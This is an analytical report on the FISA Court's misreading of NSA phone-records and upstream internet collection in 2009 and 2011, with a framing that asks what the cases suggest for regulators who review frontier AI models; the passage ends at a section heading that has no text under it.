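# What the Surveillance Court's Misunderstanding of NSA Systems Suggests for Regulators of Frontier AI

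## The surveillance court, the two NSA programs and the reviewers of frontier AI

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC, or the surveillance court) is a federal court in Washington, D.C., that rules in secret on government requests to carry out surveillance for foreign intelligence. Congress created it in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). From 2006 onward, its judges approved two very large programs run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. One program gathered records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the other intercepted internet traffic. In 2009 and again in 2011, the judges found that they had approved a program based on a wrong description. In the 2009 case, the NSA conceded that no single person at the agency had fully understood the system.

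Like the surveillance court, officials who review advanced AI systems judge systems they did not build, and much of what they know comes from the builder. Whether the court's misunderstanding of the NSA programs is a fair warning to them depends a good deal on how the court got its facts.

### How facts reach the court

The Chief Justice of the United States picks the 11 members of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from sitting federal district judges. They serve part-time, for at most seven years, and take turns on duty in Washington a week at a time. The court says on its website that its proceedings on government applications are closed and *ex parte*, meaning that the government is the only party. Ordinary courts handle search warrants the same way, because a suspect who heard about the warrant could hide the evidence.

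That arrangement suited the court's original work, which was to decide whether the government could watch one named person or tap one line. In 2004 the government first asked the court to approve a bulk collection program. Former judges told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a federal watchdog that studied the court after the leaks of 2013, that they had been comfortable with one-sided hearings on individual requests but thought opposing views would have helped them greatly on new programs. A request to tap one suspect's phone depends mostly on facts about the suspect, while a request to approve a program depends on facts about databases, software and the habits of the analysts who use them.

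The judges question the government's applications. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the routine in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The government sends a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer checks the draft against the statute, calls the Justice Department about gaps, and writes an analysis for the judge, who can demand more information, impose conditions or call a hearing. The approval rate above 99 percent that critics had cited counts only final applications. From July through September 2013, by the court's count, 24.4 percent of matters ended with substantive changes to the information supplied or the powers granted. So the court was not a rubber stamp, but its routine relied entirely on documents, phone calls, meetings and testimony, and the government was the other party to all of them.

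The surveillance court received the facts about the two NSA programs in four main forms. Agency officials signed sworn declarations about how a program worked and why the country needed it, and a judge could question a witness from the agency under oath. The government filed periodic reports on how it had carried out earlier orders. For some programs, senior officials submitted certifications, formal written statements that the program meets the conditions in the law. Finally, the government filed notices when something had gone wrong, including before 2010. Under the November 2010 version of Rule 13 of the court's rules, the government must immediately tell the judge in writing if it "discovers" a material misstatement or omission in something it filed, or a failure to comply with an order. Officials cannot report an error that none of them has noticed.

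Hardly anyone else was in a position to notice. When Walton wrote, FISA gave the court no way to invite outside views. Companies that received the court's orders for business records could challenge them, but none had done so by July 2013. A phone company would also have known little about what the NSA did with the records after delivery. Congress has since changed the law, and the court now has a pool of cleared outside advisers, some of them technologists, which it did not have in 2009 or 2011.

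### Phone records under Section 215

The first program rested on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk since late 2001 on the President's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the surveillance court to authorize the program, so the judges set rules for an operation that had already been running for more than four years.

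The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order* (2006), signed by Judge Malcolm Howard on 24 May, directed phone companies to hand over all their call records every day. These records were metadata, which is information about a communication without its content. They included the two numbers, time and duration of each call, and technical details such as the device's identifier, but not the subscriber's name, address or financial information. Howard understood that most of the calls would have at least one end in the United States, and that many would be purely local.

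The government argued that it had to collect all the records because nobody can know in advance which ones will matter. If analysts learn today that a certain number belongs to a terrorist, they want to see whom it called last year. The privacy protection therefore had to come after collection, when someone searched the archive. An analyst could search only with a number that met the RAS standard, short for "reasonable, articulable suspicion". The analyst had to be able to state facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a link between the number and one of the terrorist groups listed in the order. An American's exercise of free speech was not enough. One of seven designated NSA officials had to approve each search. By 2014, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, 22 officials could make the RAS decision.

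Analysts started from an approved number, known as a seed, and followed calls outward from it, a process called contact chaining. The first "hop" returned every number in direct contact with the seed, the second returned every number in contact with those, and the third went one step further. If every number had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, a single seed would lead to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. The choice of seeds was therefore very important, because one number that failed the RAS standard could expose the calling records of a great many people whom nobody suspected of anything.

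Howard's order placed further controls on the archive. The software had to log who searched, when and for what. NSA lawyers were to brief the analysts, approve any seed that seemed to belong to an American, and spot-check incoming records to make sure they included no content. The Justice Department was to review a sample of the justifications for searches at least every ninety days, and the NSA had to destroy the records after five years. Each renewal application, filed roughly every ninety days, had to include a report on the searches made and on how the NSA had applied the RAS standard. These were serious controls, but all the supervisors worked in the executive branch, and the court saw their work through the government's reports.

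The public learned of the program only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it to the press. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later concluded that Section 215 had never provided an adequate legal basis for it. The board was objecting to the court's reading of the statute, so its objection would apply even if every description the judges received had been accurate.

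### Internet traffic under Section 702

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in 2008. It allows the government to compel American communications companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The collection includes the content of messages, so it reveals more than call records do. The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans or anyone inside the United States, although it will collect Americans' messages when they write to a foreign target.

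The judges review the rules for collection, while the agencies choose the individual targets. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications that name categories of foreign intelligence, such as terrorism, and cover up to a year of collection. They also submit targeting procedures, which set out how analysts must establish that a person is foreign and abroad, and minimization procedures, which govern how agencies handle Americans' information after collecting it. Later applications also include separate rules on searching the collected data. The court normally has 30 days to decide whether the package satisfies the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. According to the government's booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, three NSA analysts now review each proposed target, and the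 Justice Department checks every targeting decision.

The NSA has collected communications under this law in two ways. In the first, a service provider, such as an email company, hands over a targeted account's communications. In the second, called upstream collection, the NSA intercepts traffic in transit with help from the companies that run the networks. Equipment scans the passing data for identifiers linked to a target, such as an email address, and keeps what matches.

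Upstream collection is harder to describe to a judge than the other program. A lawyer can explain what it means to hand over the contents of an account, but what a network device collects when it finds a match depends on how software has packaged the data. The device may not be able to isolate "the target's communications." The court's 2011 findings concerned this problem, because the NSA had been acquiring bundles of messages even when only one message in a bundle involved a target.

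Section 702 expired in June 2026 while Congress argued over its renewal, but existing court orders let the agencies continue collecting until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

### Why approval depended on the rules

The court considered both programs lawful only with their minimization procedures, which are court-approved rules that limit how an agency may collect, search, keep and share Americans' information. These rules included the RAS standard, the five-year limit on storage and the restrictions on passing Americans' names to other agencies.

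Rules of this kind were one of the court's two reasons for approving the collection of phone records, as Judge Walton explained in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March. Nearly all the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating, and the government could not otherwise have lawfully collected them in bulk. Walton wrote that this alone would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse the application. The court approved it because the government had explained under oath why it needed the records, and because procedures tightly restricted access to them.

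The judges therefore needed to know whether the NSA was obeying the procedures, but they had little evidence beyond the government's word. Given the scale of the program and the executive branch's expertise, Walton wrote, the court "must rely heavily on the government to monitor this program". The court's main source of evidence about the NSA was thus the NSA itself. Such an arrangement can work for years with an honest agency, but only if the agency also knows what its systems are doing.

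### Frontier models and the people who review them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means the same model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. As the technology improves, last year's frontier model may no longer qualify.

The training pipeline is the data, code, reward signals, practice environments and checks that produce such a model. Training usually starts with a very large collection of text and other material. Software adjusts the model's many billions of internal numbers until the model becomes good at predicting what comes next. Developers then train it further on examples of the behavior they want and set it to work in practice environments, such as a simulated computer with a faulty program to repair. A reward signal, which is a score from an automatic test, a person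 or another model, determines which behavior the training strengthens. Developers also filter out unwanted data and test for dangerous abilities. At a large company, many teams build these parts and change them often. No one writes the finished model's behavior line by line, so even an engineer who knew the whole pipeline could not tell from it what the model will do.

Outside reviewers of these systems now include regulators with legal powers over developers, government institutes that test models (often by agreement with the company), and private auditors and research groups that a developer hires or lets in. Most work from the developer's written reports and its answers to their questions, many can run their own tests on the model, and a few see internal records. Being able to test the model gives reviewers an advantage over the surveillance court's judges, who had no way to try out the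 NSA's database. Testing helps less with the pipeline, because a conversation with a finished model reveals little about which data went into it or what the reward signals favored.

A comprehension gap is a difference between what a reviewer believes a system does and what it actually does, caused by a lack of understanding rather than deceit. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it removed a set of test questions from the training data, so the model's score on them is a fair measure of its ability. The engineers removed the only copy they knew about, but a second copy went into training under another name. The regulator is now wrong about the model, though nobody lied. If someone at the company had known about the second copy and kept quiet, that would be a lack of candor, meaning a failure to disclose what the overseen body knows and should tell. The two problems need different remedies,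 because a penalty for concealment may persuade people to share what they know but does nothing about what they have not found out.

The surveillance court misunderstood the NSA's systems for years, despite sworn declarations, regular reports and several layers of internal supervision. Are the officials who review frontier models and training pipelines in the same position? If so, what would help a developer understand its own system well enough to describe it correctly, and help a regulator check the description?

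## When no one at the agency understands the whole system: the phone records program in 2009

A comprehension gap can begin inside an agency, long before anyone describes the system to a judge. In a large system, each team usually knows its own part. The engineers know what the software compares, the lawyers know what the court ordered, and the analysts know what appears on their screens. *Distributed ignorance* is the condition in which nobody has combined this knowledge into an understanding of the whole system. The reviewer then receives a description that nobody can vouch for, even if everyone who worked on it was careful.

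No one at the NSA understood the whole phone records program from the time court supervision began in May 2006 until at least February 2009. An error involving a tool called the alert list exposed this problem, and the declassified filings are detailed enough to trace how the error passed from one person to the next.

### How the alert list worked

The alert list was a set of phone numbers that interested the NSA's counterterrorism analysts. Phone companies delivered new call records every day, and software compared them with the list. If a foreign number on the list had been in contact with an American number, or an American number on the list with a foreign one, the software notified a supervisor. The alerts were meant to help analysts decide what to look at first. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, explained the process in a sworn declaration attached to the Department of Justice's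 *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009).

The NSA had divided the list into numbers approved under the RAS standard and numbers that had not been approved. An alert on an approved number set off automatic contact chaining through the archive. If the number was unapproved, the alert set off no chaining there, but it showed the supervisor that the number was active and might be worth assessing. A separate database, the station table, held the result of every RAS assessment the agency had made, and the software used it to keep unapproved numbers from serving as seeds.

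On 15 January 2009 the alert list contained 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935 had met the RAS standard. The software was therefore checking Americans' call records every day against thousands of numbers that nobody had approved for that use. The government conceded that the court's orders had not permitted this.

The harm was narrower than the figures suggest. An alert on an unapproved number revealed one contact, without the second and third hops that make chaining intrusive, and until January 2008 the software hid the American number from the analyst. After the problem surfaced, the NSA reviewed all 275 intelligence reports it had drawn from the phone records and found none that started from an unapproved seed, although in one case a number had been approved only after it triggered an alert. Still, for more than two years the government wrongly told the court that the numbers on the alert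 list met the RAS standard.

### How the wrong description reached the court

In April 2006, while the government was preparing its first application, the NSA's inspector general's office suggested spelling out the alert process in the proposed order. Nobody acted on the suggestion, and neither the application nor Judge Howard's order of 24 May mentioned an alert list.

The next afternoon, staff in the Signals Intelligence Directorate, the part of the NSA that collects and analyzes communications, emailed draft operating procedures to the agency's lawyers. A close reader could have inferred from the draft that the list would include unapproved numbers. About four hours later, a lawyer agreed to the procedures after adding a reminder that analysts could not access the archived data until a number met the RAS standard. As far as Alexander could tell, neither office thought the unapproved numbers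 on the list needed study.

The NSA's first report to the court was due in August, and a managing lawyer drafted it on Saturday the 12th. He described the alert list as though every foreign number on it had met the standard and every American number had qualified on related grounds. His description matched a similar alert process that the NSA already had in another program, according to the agency's *Business Records FISA NSA Review* (2009). He told his colleagues that the draft was not ready to go, invited them to edit it freely, and asked for a check to "make sure everything I have [said] is absolutely true".

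The main reviewer in the Signals Intelligence Directorate thought the description was legally correct, even though it left out one of the list's two parts, because the lawyers had approved the procedures and written the report, and because no chaining could begin from an unapproved number. The lawyer relied on the operational staff to catch factual mistakes, while the reviewer deferred to the lawyers on what counted as a correct statement. Alexander concluded that the key people had never fully understood what the others meant by the terms in the report, and that neither office had realized it.

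The NSA filed the report, which was about 18 pages long, on 18 August 2006. Judge Howard had received it the day before, and at a hearing on the 18th he asked the agency's witness to affirm that it was true and accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quoted the exchange in a footnote in 2009. Howard probably couldn't have learned more by asking, because a truthful witness could have affirmed the report without knowing how the list worked.

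Every later report up to December 2008 repeated the description in much the same form. Each report also gave a figure for the size of the alert list. An accurate figure might have exposed the mistake, but the 3,980 numbers reported in August 2006 and the 27,090 reported in December 2008 were totals of the approved numbers in the station table. Those totals excluded unapproved numbers, so they were consistent with the false description. About ten weeks after the date of the last count, the actual alert list had about 9,000 fewer numbers than that count, and most of the numbers on the list were unapproved.

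The correct facts were available inside the agency throughout. When the court asked who had known that the list included unapproved numbers, Alexander named staff who knew or may have known. Five of them (a program manager, two deputies and two lawyers) were also on the distribution list for the reports to the court, though he cautioned that people on a distribution list do not necessarily read what they receive. Many other employees handled the alerts and could have seen that unapproved numbers were triggering them, but he thought they probably did not know what the court had been told.

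Internal supervision did not correct the problem. The inspector general's office, the lawyers and the compliance office all reviewed the program, but they looked almost entirely at whether analysts were searching the archive properly. In September 2006 the inspector general's office judged the program's controls adequate and, in several respects, stricter than the court required. Staff in the Signals Intelligence Directorate had told that office, too, that the numbers on the alert list met the RAS standard. Operational and oversight staff met monthly until January 2008, when managers decided the meetings were no longer necessary. Justice Department lawyers attended at least eight oversight sessions, and the NSA found no sign that anyone had raised the problem at them.

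The mistake surfaced on 9 January 2009, when Justice Department lawyers visiting the NSA asked about the alert process and someone from the Signals Intelligence Directorate described it. The lawyers realized that the court might have read a different description. They wrote to the NSA the same day to confirm what they had heard, received an answer on the 14th, and notified the court on the 15th.

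### The dispute over "archived" data

The NSA had thought it could compare unapproved numbers with the records because of how it interpreted "archived data." The court's orders said that "access to the archived data" required a number that met the RAS standard. According to Alexander, the NSA normally used "archived data" to mean records stored in the databases that analysts search, not newly arrived records that software was still sorting and formatting. On this reading, the RAS standard applied to chaining in the archive but not to the alert list, which the NSA compared with incoming records.

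Judge Walton wrote in his order of 2 March 2009 that this interpretation "strains credulity". He could not see why the court would have made a central safeguard depend on which database held a record when someone used it. The NSA decided when and where to archive the records, so its reading would have made compliance optional. The orders also allowed the NSA to analyze the records only by the procedures described in the government's application, a restriction the Department of Justice quoted in a footnote. The application did not describe an alert list, so the agency would have lacked permission even if "archived" had meant what its staff thought.

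The private reading of "archived" may explain why engineers and lawyers were comfortable running the list, but it does not by itself explain the false description in the reports to the court. Someone who believed that the listed numbers needed no approval had no reason to tell the court that the numbers had been approved. Alexander attributed the false description mainly to the misunderstanding between the lawyer and the reviewer. He added that, on the technical side, there had been "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of how the system fitted together, and that this "probably also contributed".

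This admission was therefore a secondary explanation in Alexander's account. Someone with a complete technical understanding could have helped only if they had also read the reports. Walton gave the admission more weight because he was considering whether he could rely on the NSA's next description. He wrote that the NSA was still working out how its own systems and staff interacted with the phone records, so nobody at the agency or elsewhere could say "with adequate certainty" that it was following the rules.

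Walton also doubted that vocabulary was the main problem. Alexander had remarked that the lawyers' approval of the alert procedures was unsurprising, since the NSA did similar things with data it collected under other legal powers. Walton answered that, if so, the real cause was a decision to treat the phone records like any others. The government came close to agreeing by August, when it acknowledged in the Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) that the NSA had in several instances handled the phone records as it handled other collections, without enough regard for the special rules. This habit explains more of what went wrong than the meaning of one word does.

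### Failures beyond the alert list

Analysts, for example, often worked with several collections at once, only some of which fell under the court's rules. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the court-supervised records without realizing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had first checked against the RAS standard. The NSA had trained its newly authorized analysts in the court's procedures, but this did little to help analysts who did not know which data they were searching.

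The agency suspended the 31 analysts' access until they received more training. It also changed the search tool so that an analyst had to switch on access to the phone records and acknowledge doing so. One analyst did not install the new version and searched with five unapproved numbers. Then, between about 10 December 2008 and 23 January 2009, two analysts searched with 280 unapproved numbers, apparently with the new version installed.

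A fuller audit found three more analysts, who had used 14 unapproved numbers between November and January. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance Incidents* (2009), each believed they were searching a different database. They had two screens on their desks, which gave them access to the restricted and unrestricted records at the same time. None of the 14 numbers was American, and none of the searches led to an intelligence report.

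The first attempt to repair the alert list also failed. Engineers meant to load a new list of only approved numbers, but from 20 to 24 January they mistakenly ran the system on the approved part of the station table, the same table that had supplied the wrong counts. That part included about 600 American numbers that had never received the legal review the court required. Forty-six of them generated alerts before the NSA shut the process down.

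On 17 February 2009 the government filed its explanation of the alert list and told the court that no further action was necessary. The next day, NSA technical staff found signs that a second automated tool had been searching the phone records with unapproved numbers, and they confirmed it on the 19th. When an analyst looked up a number, the tool showed how many calls the number had made or received, how many other numbers it had been in contact with, and the dates of the first and last calls. The tool combined totals from several databases without showing which ones it had used. Since May 2006, other programs had usually run the tool in the background, so analysts with no authority to see the phone records had been receiving information from them without knowing it.

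The NSA responded with a stronger technical barrier called Emphatic Access Restriction. From 20 February, automated programs could not reach the archive used for chaining, and a manual search there had to start from an approved number. Unlike the earlier fixes, this one did not depend on an analyst noticing which database was open. Alexander expected any problems still to be found would be historical.

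Walton was not persuaded. He pointed to another case before the court, where the NSA had relied on a filter to avoid collecting too much. The filter had not worked since the site went into service on 30 July 2008, but the agency did not establish this until January 2009. He would not accept new software as proof that a problem was solved, and he saw little reason to think that the discovery of 18 February would be the last.

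### Checking the whole system

By then the NSA had begun an end-to-end review, a check of every component of a system against every rule that applies to it. It completed its report on 25 June 2009. Engineers, lawyers and intelligence staff diagrammed the phone records' whole path, from the companies' deliveries to the finished intelligence reports. The agency counted its previous lack of such an overview among the causes of the original errors.

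The team then extracted 93 requirements from the court's March order and the government's filings, and translated the legal ones into technical requirements. It used a standard set of questions to help identify which systems handled the phone records, then assessed those systems in more depth. The review covered 8 major components and 248 sub-components. The team examined them as they had been before the recent repairs, so that the repairs would not hide earlier faults. It also reviewed training, audits, management controls and how analysts did their work.

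The review identified nine areas of concern beyond the problems already reported. One was a database of individual call records, which analysts used to check the details of particular calls. The NSA's compliance office had never audited the database because it did not know the database existed. The NSA later audited samples of the earlier searches and found nothing improper, but until then the office could not have told the court whether the searches were proper.

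Several other findings concerned who had access to search results. Only 20 analysts in the responsible unit could search the bulk records, but they routinely shared their results with a much larger group in an agency where more than a thousand people worked on counterterrorism. The NSA had not described this practice in its periodic reports to the court before May 2009. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could also open a database of search results that still contained Americans' identifying details. In the summer of 2008 the NSA disabled the button that led to the database, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in until June 2009.

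The remaining findings varied in seriousness. Developers testing a new program had unknowingly searched the phone records 20 times. When analysts had linked several identifiers to one person, they had treated approval of one as approval of all. In fewer than ten cases, by an early estimate, an American number had skipped legal review because someone picked the wrong menu option. The review also found that the court's orders did not fit the NSA's network. The orders required technical staff to process the records on select machines over encrypted connections, but the NSA had designated no such machines and relied on guarded buildings and access controls instead of encrypting its internal lines. Here the agency proposed to correct the description and leave the network as it was.

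The National Security Agency found no single cause. It blamed a "basic lack of shared understanding" among the people responsible for operations, technology, law and oversight, made worse by the system's complexity and by supervisors' focus on what analysts did with the records. The way the tools were developed was part of the problem. Of the 19 analytic tools the team examined, 12 belonged to the agency's central, documented architecture. Engineers in the counterterrorism organization had wholly or partly built the other seven to keep up with changing needs, with limited control over versions and changes, so even an accurate description could soon have gone out of date.

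The NSA was examining itself, and the court had no independent inventory to compare with the agency's diagram. But the findings were often embarrassing, and several concerned practices that nobody had reported in three years of ordinary supervision. The agency found these practices by following the data through the system, while its earlier audits had mostly checked samples of searches in places the auditors already knew about.

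### Access restricted and restored

On 2 March 2009, before the review had finished, Walton issued an order finding that the court's approvals had rested since May 2006 on a "flawed depiction" of how the NSA used the phone records. He wrote that the NSA had broken the protective rules so often and so systematically that this part of the program "has never functioned effectively". He also held the government responsible for not making sure its officials understood the alert list, whatever had caused the false statements.

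Even so, Walton let the companies keep delivering their records. The government had repeatedly told the court that the program was vital to national security, and judges had found it lawful as long as the NSA obeyed the rules. Walton had doubts about the program's importance. The government had cited three preliminary FBI investigations that grew out of it, but merely opening a preliminary investigation did not seem particularly significant to him after nearly three years of collection. Still, stopping the deliveries might have permanently deprived the government of useful information, while restricting access dealt directly with the misuse he had found.

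The NSA could now search the records for intelligence only with the court's permission, case by case. If it had to act at once against an imminent threat to someone's life, it could search first and notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Technical staff kept access for maintenance and for building compliance tools. When the review was complete, the government had to report the results, submit sworn statements about the program's value, and attest that tests had shown its technical fixes worked. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009), which Walton signed later in March, continued the collection until 29 May on these terms.

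The government delivered its report in August. To answer doubts about the program's value, the Department of Justice cited 27 full FBI investigations that agents had opened at least partly because of leads from the phone records. It also said it would ask the court to let the NSA approve numbers itself again. The court agreed on 3 September 2009 and stopped requiring case-by-case permission, according to a summary by the Director of National Intelligence reposted as *DNI Clapper writes*.

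Less than three weeks later, a Justice Department lawyer telephoned or visited the court with news of another likely violation.

The September order allowed analysts to pass search results to colleagues only if they had received training in the rules. An analyst had emailed a summary of one search to a list of 189 people working on a particular threat, and only 53 of them had the training. A recipient raised this with the compliance office, which sent guidance on 21 September forbidding the practice. The counterterrorism organization repeated the warning on the morning of the 22nd. That afternoon a second analyst sent the list a situation report containing information from another search.

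Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Further Compliance Incidents* (2009) that he was "deeply troubled" that this had happened only weeks after the government completed a review meant to reassure him. He summoned officials to a hearing on 28 September and asked for people who knew the facts in detail and people senior enough to speak for the executive branch. The review had identified the sharing of results as a concern, but the agency had not applied the new rule to its email lists.

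Part of the remedy was again to settle what a phrase meant. The NSA told its staff that "query results in any form" covered information of any kind derived from the phone records, and it limited the relevant email lists to trained personnel. The court renewed the program on 30 October.

Walton's questions had become more technical by then. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Supplemental Opinion and Order* (2009) of 5 November, he asked about searches that used a number linked to a terrorist group only in the past. Phone companies reassign old numbers, so such a search could return the calls of an American who now had the number but had no connection to the group. The government's report on these searches gave only one example. Walton ordered the government to state how many it had run and what share of all searches they made up. He also wanted to know whether software limited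 each search to the right dates and, if not, how an analyst would know to limit it.

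## When the approved program is not the program that runs: upstream collection in 2011

In the phone records case, the judges knew what the NSA was collecting but misunderstood how the agency used it. In 2011 they learned that they had also misunderstood what another program collected. Since 2008 the court had approved upstream collection of single internet communications, such as an email that a foreign target sent or received, or one that mentioned the target's address. But the NSA's equipment was capturing larger units of traffic, some of which contained messages between people who had no connection to any target.

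This is a second form of the comprehension gap. The reviewer checks the rules carefully, but against a system that differs from the one running. Staff can then follow every rule and still fail to protect people.

### What the equipment captured

Computers split anything they send over the internet into packets, small blocks of data that the receiving device puts back together. *Government's Response to the Court's Briefing Order of May 9, 2011* (Department of Justice, 2011), which an NSA official verified under penalty of perjury, defined a transaction as a group of packets that a device can understand together and, where applicable, display to its user. A transaction may contain a single email, or it may contain several separate communications, in which case it is called a multi-communication transaction, or MCT.

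The government blacked out its own examples before releasing the papers, but a webmail inbox illustrates the idea. Suppose a provider sent a user a page of 20 messages as a single transaction. If a selector, the NSA's term for an identifier such as a target's email address, appeared in just one message, the equipment captured all 20.

With limited exceptions, the equipment could not detect at the moment of capture whether a transaction held one message or many. Each provider packages data in its own way and changes the format whenever that suits its business, and users' settings vary it further. Software that could find the boundaries between messages might therefore fail after a change in format. The NSA could not reliably split a transaction afterward either, because removing part of it might make the rest unreadable. An analyst could copy one message into another system, but the original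 transaction remained intact. The Department of Justice compared collecting whole transactions to seizing an entire ledger because one page falls within a search warrant.

A filter was meant to keep out wholly domestic communications, those whose sender and recipients are all in the United States. It checked IP addresses, the numbers that tell networks where to send a packet. But an email usually travels in several legs, and its packets show only the addresses at the two ends of the current leg. If an email from Ohio to Texas passes through a foreign server, it looks like international traffic for part of the trip, and the filter could let it through even when working correctly.

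### Five months of questions

The NSA explained its methods to Justice Department lawyers on 21 April 2011. The government had filed one of that year's three applications for Section 702 collection the day before, and it filed the other two the day after. On 2 May the government told the court in a letter, the Department of Justice's *Clarification of National Security Agency's Upstream Collection* (2011), that a captured unit could include emails with no connection to a target. Officials were still working out what this meant, including whether it weakened the filter.

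John Bates, the court's presiding judge, replied on 9 May by asking how long the NSA had been collecting transactions, how this fit with what the government had told the court, and why the agency could not separate the messages. He also raised a criminal statute that forbids officials to use the results of unauthorized electronic surveillance, and ended by asking whether there was anything else the court should know.

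The government answered on 1 June that the NSA had captured transactions in this way since before the court first approved Section 702 collection. It still thought that the NSA rarely collected domestic messages. Two tests in May had found almost none, and apart from one incident caused by a provider's error, no analyst had ever reported finding a wholly domestic communication in the upstream data.

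That last point was weak evidence, because the NSA had been relying on analysts to notice messages they had no reason to read. Officials inadvertently showed this in September, when they told Bates that the domestic messages they had since found were of no intelligence interest, so analysts would probably never have opened them in their ordinary work.

Bates told Justice Department officials in July that he still had serious concerns. The NSA then had analysts examine a random sample of transactions by hand. Senators Wyden and Udall had asked in April for an estimate of how much the program collected on Americans, according to the timeline in emptywheel's *The Reclassification of Details on the 2011 Upstream Fight* (2017), a post on a surveillance blog. The court, unlike the senators, could withhold its approval. Collection continued because the law kept the old authorizations in force while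 Bates extended his 30-day deadline three times.

### The sample

The NSA captured about 13.25 million upstream transactions between January and June 2011, roughly 9 percent of the internet communications it acquired under Section 702. Analysts examined 50,440 of them, with these results.

| Type of transaction | Number | Share of sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single communication | 45,359 | 89.9% |
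| MCT, no wholly domestic communication found | 4,847 | 9.6% |
| MCT with at least one wholly domestic communication | 10 | 0.02% |
| MCT that analysts could not classify | 224 | 0.4% |
| **Total** | **50,440** | **100%** |

From the ten positive cases, the NSA estimated that in six months it had captured between 996 and 4,965 MCTs containing a wholly domestic communication. Bates doubled and rounded these figures to between 2,000 and 10,000 a year.

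Bates questioned the figures at a closed hearing on 7 September. The Department of Justice (2017) released the transcript after a request from the New York Times. *NSA Declassifies Internet Surveillance Files from 2011 Case* (Savage, 2017) reports that the newspaper also went to court to get files from the case. Bates, who called himself "a fairly ignorant mathematician", noticed that the NSA had drawn its sample from data still in its system on 14 July. The agency had already deleted some transactions, and nobody at the hearing knew how many. He pointed out that if it had deleted half of what it captured, every estimate would have to double.

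Two days later, the Department of Justice (2011) answered that the NSA had deleted about 18,446 transactions. That was 0.14 percent of the total, so the deletions could hardly have changed the estimate. But the NSA had not known this when it presented the sample as representative.

Bates also doubted the agency's claim that none of the 224 unclassified MCTs was likely to contain a domestic message. Chris Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, said analysts had checked each one for signs that it was domestic or foreign, and that the evidence in every case suggested it was foreign. Bates suspected that the 224 might instead contain more domestic messages than average, because analysts had already removed the transactions that were plainly foreign.

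The NSA estimated that it captured between 97,000 and 140,000 of these unclassifiable MCTs a year. They would far outnumber the confirmed cases if all of them contained a domestic message, but would add only a few hundred a year if they contained domestic messages at the same rate as the other MCTs. Bates eventually accepted that the number containing domestic messages was relatively small but refused to presume that it was zero.

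The largest problem was the 45,359 single communications, which made up nine-tenths of the sample. When analysts found that a transaction held only one message, they set it aside without checking whether the message was domestic, so the court had no evidence from these transactions on the question that worried it most. Bates asked whether some of them were likely to be domestic messages that mentioned a target. An official said it was possible, then conceded when pressed, "There definitely will be."

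### How Bates reached 46,000

The NSA never gave the court an estimate of how many domestic messages were among the single communications. Instead, it said that the chance of finding one there should be smaller than among MCTs, and was "certainly no greater". In a footnote to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, Bates used this assurance to derive a numerical estimate.

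- Ten of the 5,081 MCTs contained a domestic communication, which is 0.197 percent.
- About 90 percent of the 13.25 million transactions were single communications, which is 11,925,000.
- Applying 0.197 percent to 11,925,000 gives roughly 23,000 domestic communications in six months.
- Doubling that gives 46,000 a year, on top of the 2,000 to 10,000 MCTs.

Bates wrote that the NSA might be acquiring "as many as" 46,000 domestic messages among single communications. The figure is an upper limit because he used the rate for a different kind of transaction, and the NSA had said only that the rate for single communications was no higher. If it were a tenth of the rate he used, the total would be about 4,600.

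The ceiling is also uncertain because it rests on only ten cases, and the opinion gives no margin of error. This report calculated one using the standard exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.094 to 0.362 percent for 10 cases in 5,081. Applied to 11,925,000 transactions and doubled, that range becomes about 22,500 to 86,000 a year. So even if the NSA's assurance was right, sampling error alone could put the ceiling at half of Bates's figure or nearly twice it.

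NSA analysts produced more direct evidence in the 48 hours after the hearing, when they went back to the 45,359 single communications. Technical checks showed that 41,272 were not wholly domestic, and analysts read the other 4,087 by hand. Only 25 of those were about a target rather than to or from one, and each of the 25 had at least one participant abroad, so the analysts found no wholly domestic communications.

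If the analysts classified every message correctly, the same statistical method puts the upper limit at just under 2,000 a year, far below 46,000. That assumption is shaky because they worked fast and often had to infer where people were, and the court could not repeat the exercise. Still, theirs was the only measurement anyone had made of the right group of transactions. Bates mentions the further review in a footnote but leaves out its result.

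Elsewhere in the opinion, Bates treated the upper bound as a finding, writing that the record showed the government "knowingly acquires tens of thousands" of wholly domestic communications each year. The evidence supports thousands much better than tens of thousands.

Bates's estimate was even rougher for MCTs containing messages between someone abroad and an American who had no link to the target. The analysts had not counted these messages, because they stopped examining a message once they found a foreign participant. Bates worked from the "active user", the person whose account was exchanging data with the provider. In 17 of the sampled MCTs, this was someone in the United States who was not a target, which implied 7,000 to 8,000 such MCTs a year. In another 2,668, it was an untargeted person abroad, which implied at least 1.3 million. As an illustration, he reasoned that if only 1 percent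 of those 1.3 million contained one message involving an American or someone in the United States, that would add more than 10,000 messages.

### What the court decided

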